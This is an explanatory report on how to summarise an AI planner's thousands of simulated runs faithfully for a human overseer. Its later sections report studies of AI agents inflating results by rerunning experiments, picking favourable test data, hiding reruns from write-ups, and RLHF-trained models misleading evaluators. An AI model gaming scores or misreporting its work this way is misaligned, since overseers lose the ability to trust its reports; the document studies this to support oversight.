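# Faithful summaries of AI plans that were tested on many simulated scenarios

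## What is there to summarise after thousands of simulated runs?

A planner is an AI system that chooses a plan by simulating how candidate plans could turn out. It needs a simulator, which is a program that takes a situation and an action and computes what happens next, and a way to score the result. A run (often called a "rollout" or "playout" in the research literature) is one simulated course of events under a plan, from start to finish. The evaluated set is all the runs a planner has carried out, with the weight each received, and the run log is the stored record of them.

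Researchers have built planners for board games, delivery routes and water reservoirs. When the stakes are high, an overseer, which may be a person or a body, has to approve, change or reject the plan. The overseer has no time to review ten thousand runs and will read a page or less. The planner's records limit what that page can contain, and these records differ a good deal between planning methods.

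### How a tree search spends its runs

The best-documented method is Monte Carlo tree search. "Monte Carlo" is the usual name for estimating things by random trials. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) traces the method to 2006, when Coulom combined random simulation with a search tree and Kocsis and Szepesvári supplied the most popular rule for guiding the search. The method transformed computer Go and later became central to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) also describes uses in logistics, scheduling and the planning of security patrols.

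The program keeps a tree of situations. The root is the present situation, and each branch is an action that leads to another situation with branches of its own. The program repeats four steps until its time runs out. First, it selects a path through the existing tree, choosing one action at each fork by a fixed rule. Second, when the path reaches an untried action, it expands the tree by adding the resulting situation. Third, it simulates the remaining events from there, in the simplest version by acting at random, and scores the ending. Fourth, it updates every situation along the path by adding one to its visit count and including the new score in its average, which is its value estimate.

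The selection rule decides where the runs go. The common one, known as UCT, tries every action once and after that picks the action *a* in situation *s* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here *Q(s,a)* is the action's average score so far, *N(s)* counts the visits to the situation, and *N(s,a)* counts the visits that took this action. *C* is a constant, and Świechowski and colleagues give √2 as the usual first guess when scores run from 0 to 1. The *Q* term favours actions that have done well, while the square root is larger for actions with few trials, so an action that starts poorly can still be tried again later.

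If two actions' averages hold steady at 0.8 and 0.6, the rule gives about 870 of the first 1,000 visits to the better action and 130 to the other. After 100,000 visits, the weaker action has had only about 500. Its share has dropped from 13% to 0.5%, though neither action has become better or worse. A visit count therefore measures how much the search explored a branch, which varies with the time available, and is not a probability of anything happening. *The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020) describes the general pattern, in which the search at first prefers all actions and in the long run selects only the best.

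Real searches show the same pattern. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) gives the statistics behind one move in Breakthrough, a board game in which each side tries to get a piece across the board. The program had 25 moves to choose from and ran 7,351 repetitions. The move it played received 5,146 visits and the next best received 197, a ratio of 26 to 1. Their estimated chances of winning were much closer, at about 87% and 74%, so a reader who mistook the visit counts for odds would wrongly dismiss a good move.

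Averaging over all the runs has the same problem. Most runs follow the action the program favours, so theTOTAL average is mostly that action's average, and the bad endings of actions it rarely tried hardly affect it. Even the value estimate for a single action needs some care, because it includes early runs in which the program was still trying poor follow-up moves. Chance events are a partial exception. If the simulator chooses the weather at random and the program chooses only the actions, then among runs that took the same action from the same situation, the share with a storm estimates the simulator's probability of a storm.

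The final choice also depends on convention, since some programs play the action with the highest average and others play the one with the most visits. Browne and colleagues note that these are usually but not always the same action. In a game of Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe that Kowalski and colleagues recorded, the program chose a move with more visits over one with a very slightly better estimate.

*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that answers questions about saved search trees in plain language. The trees store the visit counts, value estimates, available actions and transition outcomes at each situation. Lu and colleagues observe that, in practice, users may see only the final action or the raw statistics.

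### Sampling scenarios, and agents that experiment

A planner can also work without a tree, by drawing a few thousand possible futures at random, running each candidate plan through them and comparing the scores. Reservoirs suit this approach, since the main unknown is how much water will arrive. Cestari, Castelletti and Formentin (2023), in *Scenario-based model predictive control of water reservoir systems*, optimised releases against a set of plausible inflows generated from past data, and tested the method on inflow records from Lake Como in Italy.

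Australian dam engineers have worked this way on a larger scale. Jordan, Seed and colleagues generated 600 random rainfall patterns for the Brisbane River catchment and checked the patterns' statistics against those of 38 major rainfall events. The engineers used a runoff model to simulate the resulting floods, then tested changes to the operating rules of the Wivenhoe and Somerset dams on them. Raymond, in a paper for the Australian dam association ANCOLD, describes ways to present thousands of flood simulations so that people can compare operating options, a problem very close to the one this report's overseer faces.

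If the runs are drawn independently and weighted equally, the share that ends in a flood estimates the simulator's probability of a flood. An engineer who wants to study rare disasters more closely may oversample violent storms and give each of those runs a smaller weight to compensate. Weighted shares, unlike raw counts, are still good estimates in that case, so the run log should include the weights.

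Agents built on language models leave a messier record. Such an agent writes a plan or a piece of code, tries it in a test environment, reads the result, changes something and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times. The log includes failures, reruns and variants the agent dropped halfway. There is no set number of tries for each idea, and every try depends on the ones before it. If 90 of 100 experiments succeeded, a reader can't tell from the count alone whether the plan works nine times in ten or the agent repeated an easy test ninety times.

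### A reservoir with two plans

The calculations from here on use an invented example. A planner has two candidate plans for operating a reservoir through a wet season. It simulates each plan in 10,000 independent runs of equal weight and gives each run a loss, in arbitrary units, based on how the run ends. Even a season without flooding has a loss of 1.

| How the run ends | Loss | Plan A: runs | Plan B: runs | Plan A: share of mean loss | Plan B: share of mean loss |
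|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flooding | 1 | 8,200 | 6,000 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Flooded farmland | 10 | 1,500 | 3,200 | 1.50 | 3.20 |
| Flooded streets | 50 | 260 | 798 | 1.30 | 3.99 |
| Dam failure | 2,000 | 40 | 2 | 8.00 | 0.40 |
| All runs | | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11.62 | 8.19 |

Plan A looks better in the typical run. It avoids flooding in 82% of runs, against 60% for Plan B, and it floods streets about a third as often. But its mean loss is higher, at 11.62 against 8.19. The whole difference comes from the 40 runs in which the dam fails, which make up 0.4% of Plan A's runs and account for about 69% of its expected loss. Without the losses from dam failure, Plan A's mean loss would be 3.62, against 7.79 for Plan B.

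Several reasonable statistics would not reveal Plan A's dam failure. The median loss is 1 under both plans. A cautious overseer might ask for the loss that 95% of runs do not exceed, which is 10 for Plan A and 50 for Plan B, and so favours A. At 99% the plans tie at 50. The dam failure appears in Plan A's figures only beyond 99.6%. The choice of statistic may therefore determine which plan is approved. An overseer who receives the typical outcome or the 95% figure will probably approve Plan A, while one who receives the mean will probably approve Plan B.

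### The world, the simulator and the runs

Suppose the overseer reads that the dam has a 0.4% chance of failing under Plan A. This could mean that the real dam has that chance of failing, that the simulated dam would fail in 0.4% of runs if the simulator ran indefinitely, or that it failed in 40 of the 10,000 runs evaluated.

Ordinary statistics can estimate a plan's overall failure rate in the simulator from the runs that were evaluated. Forty failures in 10,000 independent runs put that rate at roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, and a hundred times as many runs would narrow the range about tenfold. More runs would not make the simulator a more accurate model of the river.

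Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, warn against treating frequencies in a simulation as probabilities in the world. An event that the simulator cannot produce will be missing from every run. They also separate "weather-like" tasks, where forecasters can compare hundreds of forecasts with what happened, from "climate-like" tasks, where there may be only one forecast and no record of past ones to check. The reservoir table includes both kinds. Engineers can check the farmland figures against past wet seasons, but they have no such check for the failure of this particular dam, which the choice of plan depends on.

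Simulators learned from data have a further weakness. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes how small errors in predicting a single step accumulate over a run, so that simulated events drift away from real ones.

Planning makes matters worse because a planner picks the plan the simulator scores highest, which may be the plan the simulator is most wrong about. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for acting) strictly above another that actually performs better. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of candidate policies is large, though it also derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out a relaxed version of the problem.

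In the reservoir example, a small simulator error is enough to reverse the ranking of the plans. Suppose the simulator doubles the true probability of dam failure under both plans, and half of the runs that end in dam failure should have ended in flooded streets instead. The true mean losses are then about 7.7 for Plan A and 8.0 for Plan B, so Plan A would be better on the real river even though Plan B does better in the simulator.

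The evaluated set is the only one of these three subjects that the overseer can look up, so a summary should start there and make clear that it is describing that set. Anyone with the run log can check the claim that "the dam failed in 40 of 10,000 simulated seasons". The claim that "the dam has a 0.4% chance of failing" needs support from outside the log, such as inspection records or engineers' judgement.

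### What makes a summary faithful

A summary is faithful if a reader would draw about the same conclusions from it, on what matters to the decision, as from the evaluated set itself. A summary can be true and still fail this test. Suppose Plan A avoids flooding in 82% of runs and Plan B in 60%, but Plan A has the higher mean loss. An overseer who is told only the two percentages is likely to approve Plan A.

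Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, give the idea a mathematical form. Their subject is the range of answers a language model would give if someone asked it the same question many times. Write *R* for a set of sampled answers, *S* for a summary of them and *Y* for one further answer. The summary is ideal if

$$I(R;Y) = I(S;Y)$$

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In other words, a reader of the summary can predict the next answer exactly as well as a reader of all the samples. If a model mostly answers "Paris" but sometimes "Marseille", a summary that mentions only Paris fails, and so does one that lists both as equally likely. For a planner, *R* becomes the evaluated set and *Y* the outcome of one more run.

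Judging a summary only by how well it helps an overseer predict outcomes can miss false claims, as *MaxIM* (2026) explains. When the thing to predict is simple and the text is long, many different texts support the same prediction, so a language model can add fluent but made-up details without making the prediction worse. For example, a summary might give all the right counts but add that the dam failed because a gate jammed, when no gate jammed in any run. The overseer's forecast of losses would be just as accurate, but the overseer might then order new gates. A faithful summary therefore also needs support in the run log for every claim it makes about the runs.

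Faithfulness in this sense is separate from truth about the world. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction for news. One system, summarising an article about a London mayoral election, added the year 2016, which was correct but appeared nowhere in the article. The paper would tolerate such additions if they are accurate and improve the summary. That is reasonable for news but risky for plans, because the overseer uses the summary as evidence of what the planner tested. The reverse case matters more here. If the simulator overstates dam failure, a summary can report every run correctly and still lead the overseer to the wrong plan. The simulator then has to be fixed, because rewording the summary would only hide the fault.

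"What matters to the decision" depends on who is deciding. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, argue that a summary of an automated system's behaviour should fit the user's goal and help the user judge how likely the situations it shows are. Approving a reservoir plan means weighing outcomes against each other, and the loss of 2,000 assigned to a dam failure is a judgement the overseer may not share. If that loss is set to 1,000, the mean losses become 7.62 for Plan A and 7.99 for Plan B, so Plan A becomes preferable. The two plans break even at a loss close to 1,100. The overseer can redo this calculation in a minute from the four counts for each plan, but not from the two mean losses alone.

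## How can a summary made only of true statements mislead?

A selective summary contains only true statements, but its choice of what to mention misleads the reader about the evaluated set. Plan A from the reservoir example is easy to summarize this way. Each sentence in the table below agrees with the run log, but a reader who saw only that sentence would probably rate Plan A higher than the log justifies.

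| What the writer does | True sentence about Plan A | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Shows only the typical run | "In a typical simulated season, nothing floods." | The dam fails in 40 of 10,000 runs. |
| Gives an average without its spread | "The mean loss is 11.62, a little more than the loss from flooded farmland." | Losses run from 1 to 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 126. |
| Groups outcomes so that the worst disappears | "Streets flood, or worse, in 3% of runs, against 8% under Plan B." | Plan A has 40 dam failures and Plan B has 2. |
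| Leaves out the rejected plan | "The dam holds in 99.6% of runs." | Under Plan B it holds in 99.98%. |
| Omits how many runs the planner tried | "In a test of 100 simulated seasons, the dam never failed." | The planner ran 100 such batches. |
| Presents a lucky run as typical | "In one extreme storm, for example, Plan A prevented all flooding." | Of 50 runs with such a storm, 40 ended in dam failure. |

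The 50 extreme storms in the last row are new to the example; the other figures follow from the counts already given. The standard deviation, which measures how far single results typically lie from the average, is more than ten times the average here. A batch of 100 seasons without a failure is easy to find. The 40 failures can fall in at most 40 of the 100 batches, so at least 60 batches contain none. The grouped sentence is perhaps the most dangerous of the six, because it includes both plans and looks like a fair comparison. It adds Plan A's 40 dam failures to its 260 runs with flooded streets, and the total of 300 is still well below Plan B's 800.

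*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses "paltering" for literally true statements made with intent to mislead. Its example, written by a language model, praises a fund's strong past returns and omits its high risks. A selective summary can also mislead without that intent. For example, an engineer who reports medians out of habit would produce the first row of the table.

### Reporting the best of many

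Suppose a planner tries *n* versions of a plan that are all equally good, so that their scores differ only by chance. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance that all of them fall below *x* is Φ(*x*)ⁿ, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single score does. The average value of the highest score is then

$$E[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

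where φ is the height of the bell curve. Measured in standard deviations of a single score, the results are:

| Versions tried | Expected best score above the mean | Standard deviation of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.35 |

A single try has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of scoring at least 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, but a score that high is ordinary for the best of 1,000 tries.

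This is enough to reverse the choice between the reservoir plans. Suppose there were 1,000 versions of Plan A with trivial differences, each simulated in 10,000 fresh runs and each with a long-run mean loss of 11.62. The luckiest version would have about 21 dam failures instead of the expected 40. Its mean loss would be about 7.8, so it would appear to beat Plan B, which has a mean loss of 8.19. In another 10,000 runs, its mean loss would probably be near 11.6 again.

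The inflation is smaller when versions share the same simulated storms or build on one another, because their scores then tend to be correlated. If some versions really are better, part of the winner's lead is real. A reader can't tell luck from quality by the winning score alone, and needs at least the number of versions tried and the spread of their scores.

Selection can also help a reader who knows about it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) examines whether the highest results from a larger sample are more informative than the same number of random results. The answer depends on the shape of the noise, but selection always helps when the noise is normal and plan quality shifts all scores up or down. The last column of the table suggests why. The best of 100 scores varies less than half as much as a single random score, so a reader who knows that it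 is the best of 100 can subtract 2.51 standard deviations and get a more precise estimate of the plan's quality. A reader who takes it for a random score will overestimate the plan's quality by that amount.

In general, when quality only shifts the scores, selection helps if the logarithm of *f*/*F* curves downward and harms if it curves upward, where *f* is the probability density of a score and *F* is the chance of a score at or below that value. Exponential noise, which produces very high scores relatively often, is a harmful case, where the best of 100 scores has a standard deviation about 1.28 times that of a single score. In the reservoir example, the best run has a loss of 1 under both plans, so it is useless even to a reader who knows how the writer chose it.

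The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*, a notice about the same research, compares this to an exam in which the candidate picks the questions. Good answers prove less than they would on random questions, but a poor answer is very strong evidence against the candidate.

### When silence gives the sender away

Economists model selective reporting as a game between a sender, who has information and wants a certain decision, and a receiver, who makes the decision. The sender could be the firm that built a planner, or the planner itself if its design or training favours reports that win approval. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes the models that Grossman and Milgrom published in 1981 as ones in which the sender must tell the truth but not necessarily all of it.

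The freedom to stay silent helps a sender very little if the overseer considers why a sender would use it. Suppose a plan's dam failures per 10,000 runs are equally likely to be 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. The overseer knows that the sender has the count, and can check any count the sender shows. If every sender stayed silent, the overseer would assume the average, 20, so senders with 0 or 10 failures would do better to show their counts. Silence would then mean 20, 30 or 40, with an average of 30, so a sender with 20 would also disclose. That would leave 30 and 40, with an average of 35, so a sender with 30 would disclose too. Only senders with 40 failures would remain, so the overseer can take silence to mean 40.

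Managers nevertheless withhold a good deal. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied their reluctance to release information such as earnings forecasts, whose disclosure would change a firm's share price but not its earnings. They can stay silent because investors may not know whether a manager has a forecast at all, so a silent manager might have nothing to disclose.

The same doubt breaks the chain in the dam example. Say there is a 50% chance that the sender never counted dam failures, perhaps because the simulator doesn't model them. Senders with 0, 10 or 20 failures still disclose, while those with 30 or 40 now hide among the senders who have nothing to show. The overseer's best estimate after silence is

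$$\frac{0.5\times 20 + 0.1\times 30 + 0.1\times 40}{0.7} \approx 24$$

Readers therefore assume that a silent sender with 40 failures has about 24. If the chance that the sender has a count rises to 90%, a sender with 30 failures also discloses its count, and readers expect about 33 failures from a sender that stays silent. In Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, some investors can find out whether the firm has information. As that becomes more likely, firms disclose news that is less favourable than what they would have disclosed before.

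An overseer can use this result without any mathematics. A summary that omits the dam is a bad sign if the overseer knows that the run log has a column for dam failures. But if the overseer doesn't know which outcomes the planner recorded or how many versions it dropped, the omission could mean almost anything. A list of what the log contains is therefore useful even before anyone opens the log.

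### Winning approval with an honest test

A sender who reports every result can also gain by choosing which tests to run. In the example that opens Kamenica and Gentzkow's paper, a prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must then report the full outcome. The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win a conviction. The example's numbers apply directly to the approval of a plan.

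The plan is safe with probability 30%, and the overseer approves any plan that is at least 50% likely to be safe. The sender wants approval either way. With no test, the overseer always rejects. A perfect test would win approval 30% of the time. The sender does best with a softer test, which every safe plan passes and which an unsafe plan passes with probability 3/7. After a pass, the probability that the plan is safe is

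$$P(\text{safe}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7\times\frac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

Out of 100 plans, the 30 safe ones pass the test and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the plans that pass are therefore safe, which just meets the overseer's standard, so the overseer approves all 60. A harder test would pass fewer plans, while with any softer test, a pass would no longer persuade the overseer.

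The overseer understands all of this and still gains nothing from the test. Rejecting all 100 plans would give 70 right decisions. Following the test also gives 70, because the overseer approves 30 safe plans and rejects 40 unsafe ones. An overseer who could insist on a 90% chance that a plan is safe would do much better, because the sender would then need a test that only about 3 of the 70 unsafe plans pass.

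The 60% figure rests on strong assumptions. Both sides start from the same 30%, the overseer knows exactly how the test works and updates beliefs perfectly, and the overseer approves the plan when approval and rejection seem equally good. The most important assumption is that the sender can't abandon the rule after seeing the result. Otherwise, a sender with an unsafe plan would always report a pass, so a reported pass would carry no information and the overseer would go back to rejecting everything. Broadly, according to *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), a sender gains from being unable to deviate when its best rule has to treat identical cases differently at random, as the 3/7 rule does.

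Some institutions come close to imposing the constraint. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that American prosecutors must by law disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and that some medical journals accept only trials whose designs the researchers registered in advance. They also prove that a sender that must follow its rule does at least as well as it would under any other form of communication between the same two parties. So 60% is the maximum, and a sender with a weaker reputation for honesty can expect less.

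An overseer rarely knows the reporting rule exactly, and may have to infer it from a limited record of earlier reports. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) studies this situation with the same prosecutor and judge, and finds that a small amount of uncertainty helps the judge. A prosecutor who misled at a rate of exactly 3/7 would sometimes look untrustworthy because of an unlucky sample, and so does better by misleading less often. There is a best sample size for the judge, so a longer track record isn't always better.

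### What detail does to belief

In all the models above, the reader handles probabilities correctly. Real readers also respond to how a summary describes an outcome, and a vivid account of a single run can seem more likely than an event from that run stated on its own.

Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which each happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge the combination more probable. They asked 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations at 0.14% on average. The other group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension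 at 0.47%. Among 245 students, the estimates were 2.2% for a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America and 3.1% for a flood of that size caused by a Californian earthquake.

One objection is that the forecasters read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* answers that each group saw only one statement, so nobody had a reason to read it that way. A better defence is that the mention of Poland reminded people of a way a crisis could start that they had overlooked. In that case, the mistake was the low estimate for suspension alone. This hardly matters to someone writing a summary, because the reader's estimate still depends on which details the writer includes. Tversky and Kahneman caution that they designed their problems to provoke errors, so the results don't measure how common such errors are in ordinary life.

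A story about one successful run can make a plan look more reliable than it is. Each step in the story seems likely, and each way the plan could fail seems unlikely, but the small chances of failure add up. If a plan needs ten independent steps and each works 95% of the time, the whole plan works only about 60% of the time. A summary that follows one successful run from the first storm warning to the safe end of the season describes ten plausible steps and leaves out the roughly 40% of runs that fail.

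Readers make fewer errors with counts than with percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, yet 65% of the students gave it the higher figure. When the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, the error rate dropped to 25%, and it fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. A run log already consists of countable cases, so a writer can report "40 of 10,000 runs" as easily as "0.4%".

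Morgan and Keith made a related case in 2008 against detailed scenarios of future energy use, which analysts usually publish without probabilities. They argued that added detail makes a storyline seem more probable and other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine, so readers underestimate the range of possible futures. Past energy projections had already been overconfident.

Others defend scenarios. In *Useful Global-Change Scenarios*, Parson (2008) argues that people who refuse to write scenarios end up making unstated assumptions instead, often that the future will resemble the present. He accepts part of the criticism, however, and wants scenario writers to state probabilities where they can, mainly so that they can include extreme cases, which they now leave out for fear of making them look likely. Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018), writing about climate storylines, argue that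 exploring the limits of what is plausible can protect against false precision and surprise.

The two sides are easier to reconcile for simulated plans than for the climate, because a planner's log records how often each kind of run occurred. The overseer can read a detailed account of how the dam fails, along with the fact that it failed in 40 of 10,000 runs.

### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more frequent. If such a model summarises a planner's runs, there is reason to expect its summaries to become selective. Raters read the summary but usually not the log, so they can catch some false statements but will usually miss omissions. If they also prefer a clear, reassuring summary to one full of rare disasters,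 training will favour leaving the disasters out, even if the model has no aim of deceiving anyone.

Experiments support parts of this account. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training raised human approval of models' answers and programs but barely improved their correctness. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks and from 42.9% to 58.5% in one of the two question-answering setups. Models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from what the training rewarded.

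Liang and colleagues studied something closer to selective reporting, comparing two small Llama models before and after training for user satisfaction. In a simulated shop, where the assistant knew more about the products than the customer did, paltering (misleading with true statements) rose by 57.8%, and the associated loss to the customer nearly doubled. On a broader set of assistant tasks, paltering rose by 7.9%. An AI judge did most of the scoring. It agreed with the majority of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases, but the humans agreed poorly with each other about what counted as misleading, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

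Direct evidence is lacking for summaries of simulated plans. Neither experiment tested a model on summarising thousands of runs, and both used models far weaker than those of 2026. The argument could also fail at its second step, because raters who know the subject may reward a page for mentioning the dam. To test the argument directly, researchers could train two copies of one model to summarise run logs, with raters seeing only the page for one copy and both the page and the log for the other. If the argument is right, the copy whose raters saw only the page should leave out the 40 dam failures more often.

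## Do current AI systems report selectively on what they ran?

The evidence comes from studies of agents that work as researchers, data analysts or code reviewers and then write one report about many experiments. None of these studies asked a planner to summarise its own simulated runs, so they are only indirect evidence about the reservoir case.

A planner's report on Plan A could leave out the 40 dam failures (selection), misread the log and report 4 failures (error), or describe a test of the dam's gates that never took place (invention). A reader with the run log can often catch an error or an invention by looking up one entry. A selective report can contain only true sentences, so the reader has to compare it with the whole log.

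### Choosing which experiment to report

An AI scientist system takes a research question, runs experiments and writes a paper with little or no human help. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source examples, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both try several versions of a project and score them automatically to pick the one to develop or report. The systems had to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes, a task the researchers invented so that it could not have appeared in any model's training data.

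Machine learning researchers usually split their data into three parts. They train a model on the training data, compare versions of it on the validation data, and keep the test data for one final measurement. Picking the version with the best test score makes that measurement unreliable, because the best of many scores is partly due to luck.

To check whether the scoring step did this, Luo and colleagues took 20 projects from each system. Each project had five candidates, which ranked from 1 to 5 in the same order on training, validation and test results. The researchers then reversed only the test results, so that the best candidate had the worst test score. The scoring step chose a candidate ten times per project in each condition, or 200 times per column below.

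| Candidate's rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

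Reversing the test scores changed which candidates the systems chose, so the scoring step was not ignoring those scores. The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the worst candidate to choosing it about half the time. Agent Laboratory changed in the same direction, but by less.

The reversed candidates are artificial, since a project that does badly in training rarely does best on the test. The experiment shows what the scoring step responds to, but it doesn't measure how much real papers from these systems overstate their results. It also covers only two systems, which ran on models much weaker than those of late 2026. Still, the result doesn't depend on any intent to deceive. The scoring step had access to the test scores and used them, and a planner that picks its showcase run by outcome would have the same fault.

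Luo and colleagues also looked for deliberate cherry-picking of metrics and didn't find it. They gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy, one weighted towards strings with many shapes and the other towards strings with many colours, and corrupted the test data so that one measure gave a lower score. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which it gave the lower score. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported both in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, substituting measures of its own. This looks more like carelessness about instructions than an attempt to report the better score, though with ten runs per condition a weak preference could easily go unnoticed.

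Other choices did make the results look better. When The AI Scientist v2 picked test datasets from a list, 18% of its picks came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When the list also showed the best earlier score on each dataset, which was higher for the easy ones, that share rose to 47%. Agent Laboratory mostly picked the first four datasets on the list. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that an honest method could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had sometimes used only part of the data or made its own, and it didn't always disclose this in the paper.

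Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could catch such problems. They built sets of 200 projects for each of four flaws, half with the flaw and half without, and planted some of the rarer flaws by hand. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. For selective reporting in particular, adding the logs and code raised the share of flawed projects it caught from 32% to 67%, while its false alarm rate barely changed, from 25% to 27%.

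Newer models have knowingly repeated runs to get lucky results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Both agents repeated almost the same training run many times, so their best scores were partly luck. According to the transcripts, both recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

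Fable 5's write-up briefly mentioned the reruns but covered only some of its measures, and Sol's left them out. After discounting the inflated gains and comparing scores at similar training times, Owen and Bye found that Sol's method achieved 15% of the improvement from a recent human-designed technique and Fable 5's achieved none. They judged that the write-ups were not directly untrue, but neither disclosed that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. These omissions are very close to selective summarizing. The evidence comes from a single task with very few submissions, however, and Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating or confused.

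### The same data, opposite conclusions

An agent that analyses data makes dozens of defensible choices about what to measure, whom to include and which statistical model to fit, so it can reach a conclusion it favours without making a mistake. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested how much a stated belief affects those choices. They used four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. For each question, they gave 20 agents one belief and 20 agents the opposing belief in a short paragraph of instructions, and told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 results to report.

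Agents with opposing beliefs reported different conclusions on all four questions. On immigration, the two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. A gap of 0.008 remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with welfare attitudes, so this remaining gap must have come from the agents' choices.

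In the logs, the two groups' first-round results were nearly identical. The gap between them grew as each agent used earlier results to decide what to try next, and it widened again when the agent picked its final report. In one case, two agents got essentially the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took it as evidence for that belief, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and planned a more elaborate model.

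Reviewers mostly found nothing wrong. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40 (78%). The experts often disagreed, so the second figure is rough. More importantly, all the reviewers saw a structured summary of the chosen analysis and none of the 99 others, so they could judge whether that analysis was sound but not whether it was typical.

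Miao and colleagues propose a number for typicality, the *m*-value. Let *T* be the result of an analysis drawn at random from all the sound analyses of the same data, and let *t* be the reported result. Then

$$m = 2\min\{P(T \le t),\; P(T \ge t)\}$$

A small *m* means that few sound analyses give a result as extreme as the reported one. To estimate *m* for the immigration question, the researchers spent about $100 collecting 4,392 analyses that had passed review, from agents with opposing beliefs and from neutral ones. If human teams had reported typical analyses, 5% of their results would have had an *m*-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and among statistically significant results it was 40%.

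A small *m*-value doesn't prove that an analysis is wrong, since the best method may be one that few analysts think of. The value also depends on which agents supplied the comparison. A planner's overseer is better placed because they can check the run log to see how typical a showcased run is.

Encouraging language models to find support for a hypothesis affects their conclusions more than telling them it is plausible. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave four language models three datasets, each with a hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate. The instructions ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging a search for supporting results. Between those extremes, the share of analyses that declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible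 or implausible, without that encouragement, made only a modest difference.

In that study, an AI auditor read the full transcript of each run and passed 3,303 of 4,946. It rejected 21% of the runs with the most sceptical instructions and 57% of those whose instructions pushed hardest for support. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap in conclusions but didn't close it. As in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, an auditor with access to the records caught many problems but also missed many.

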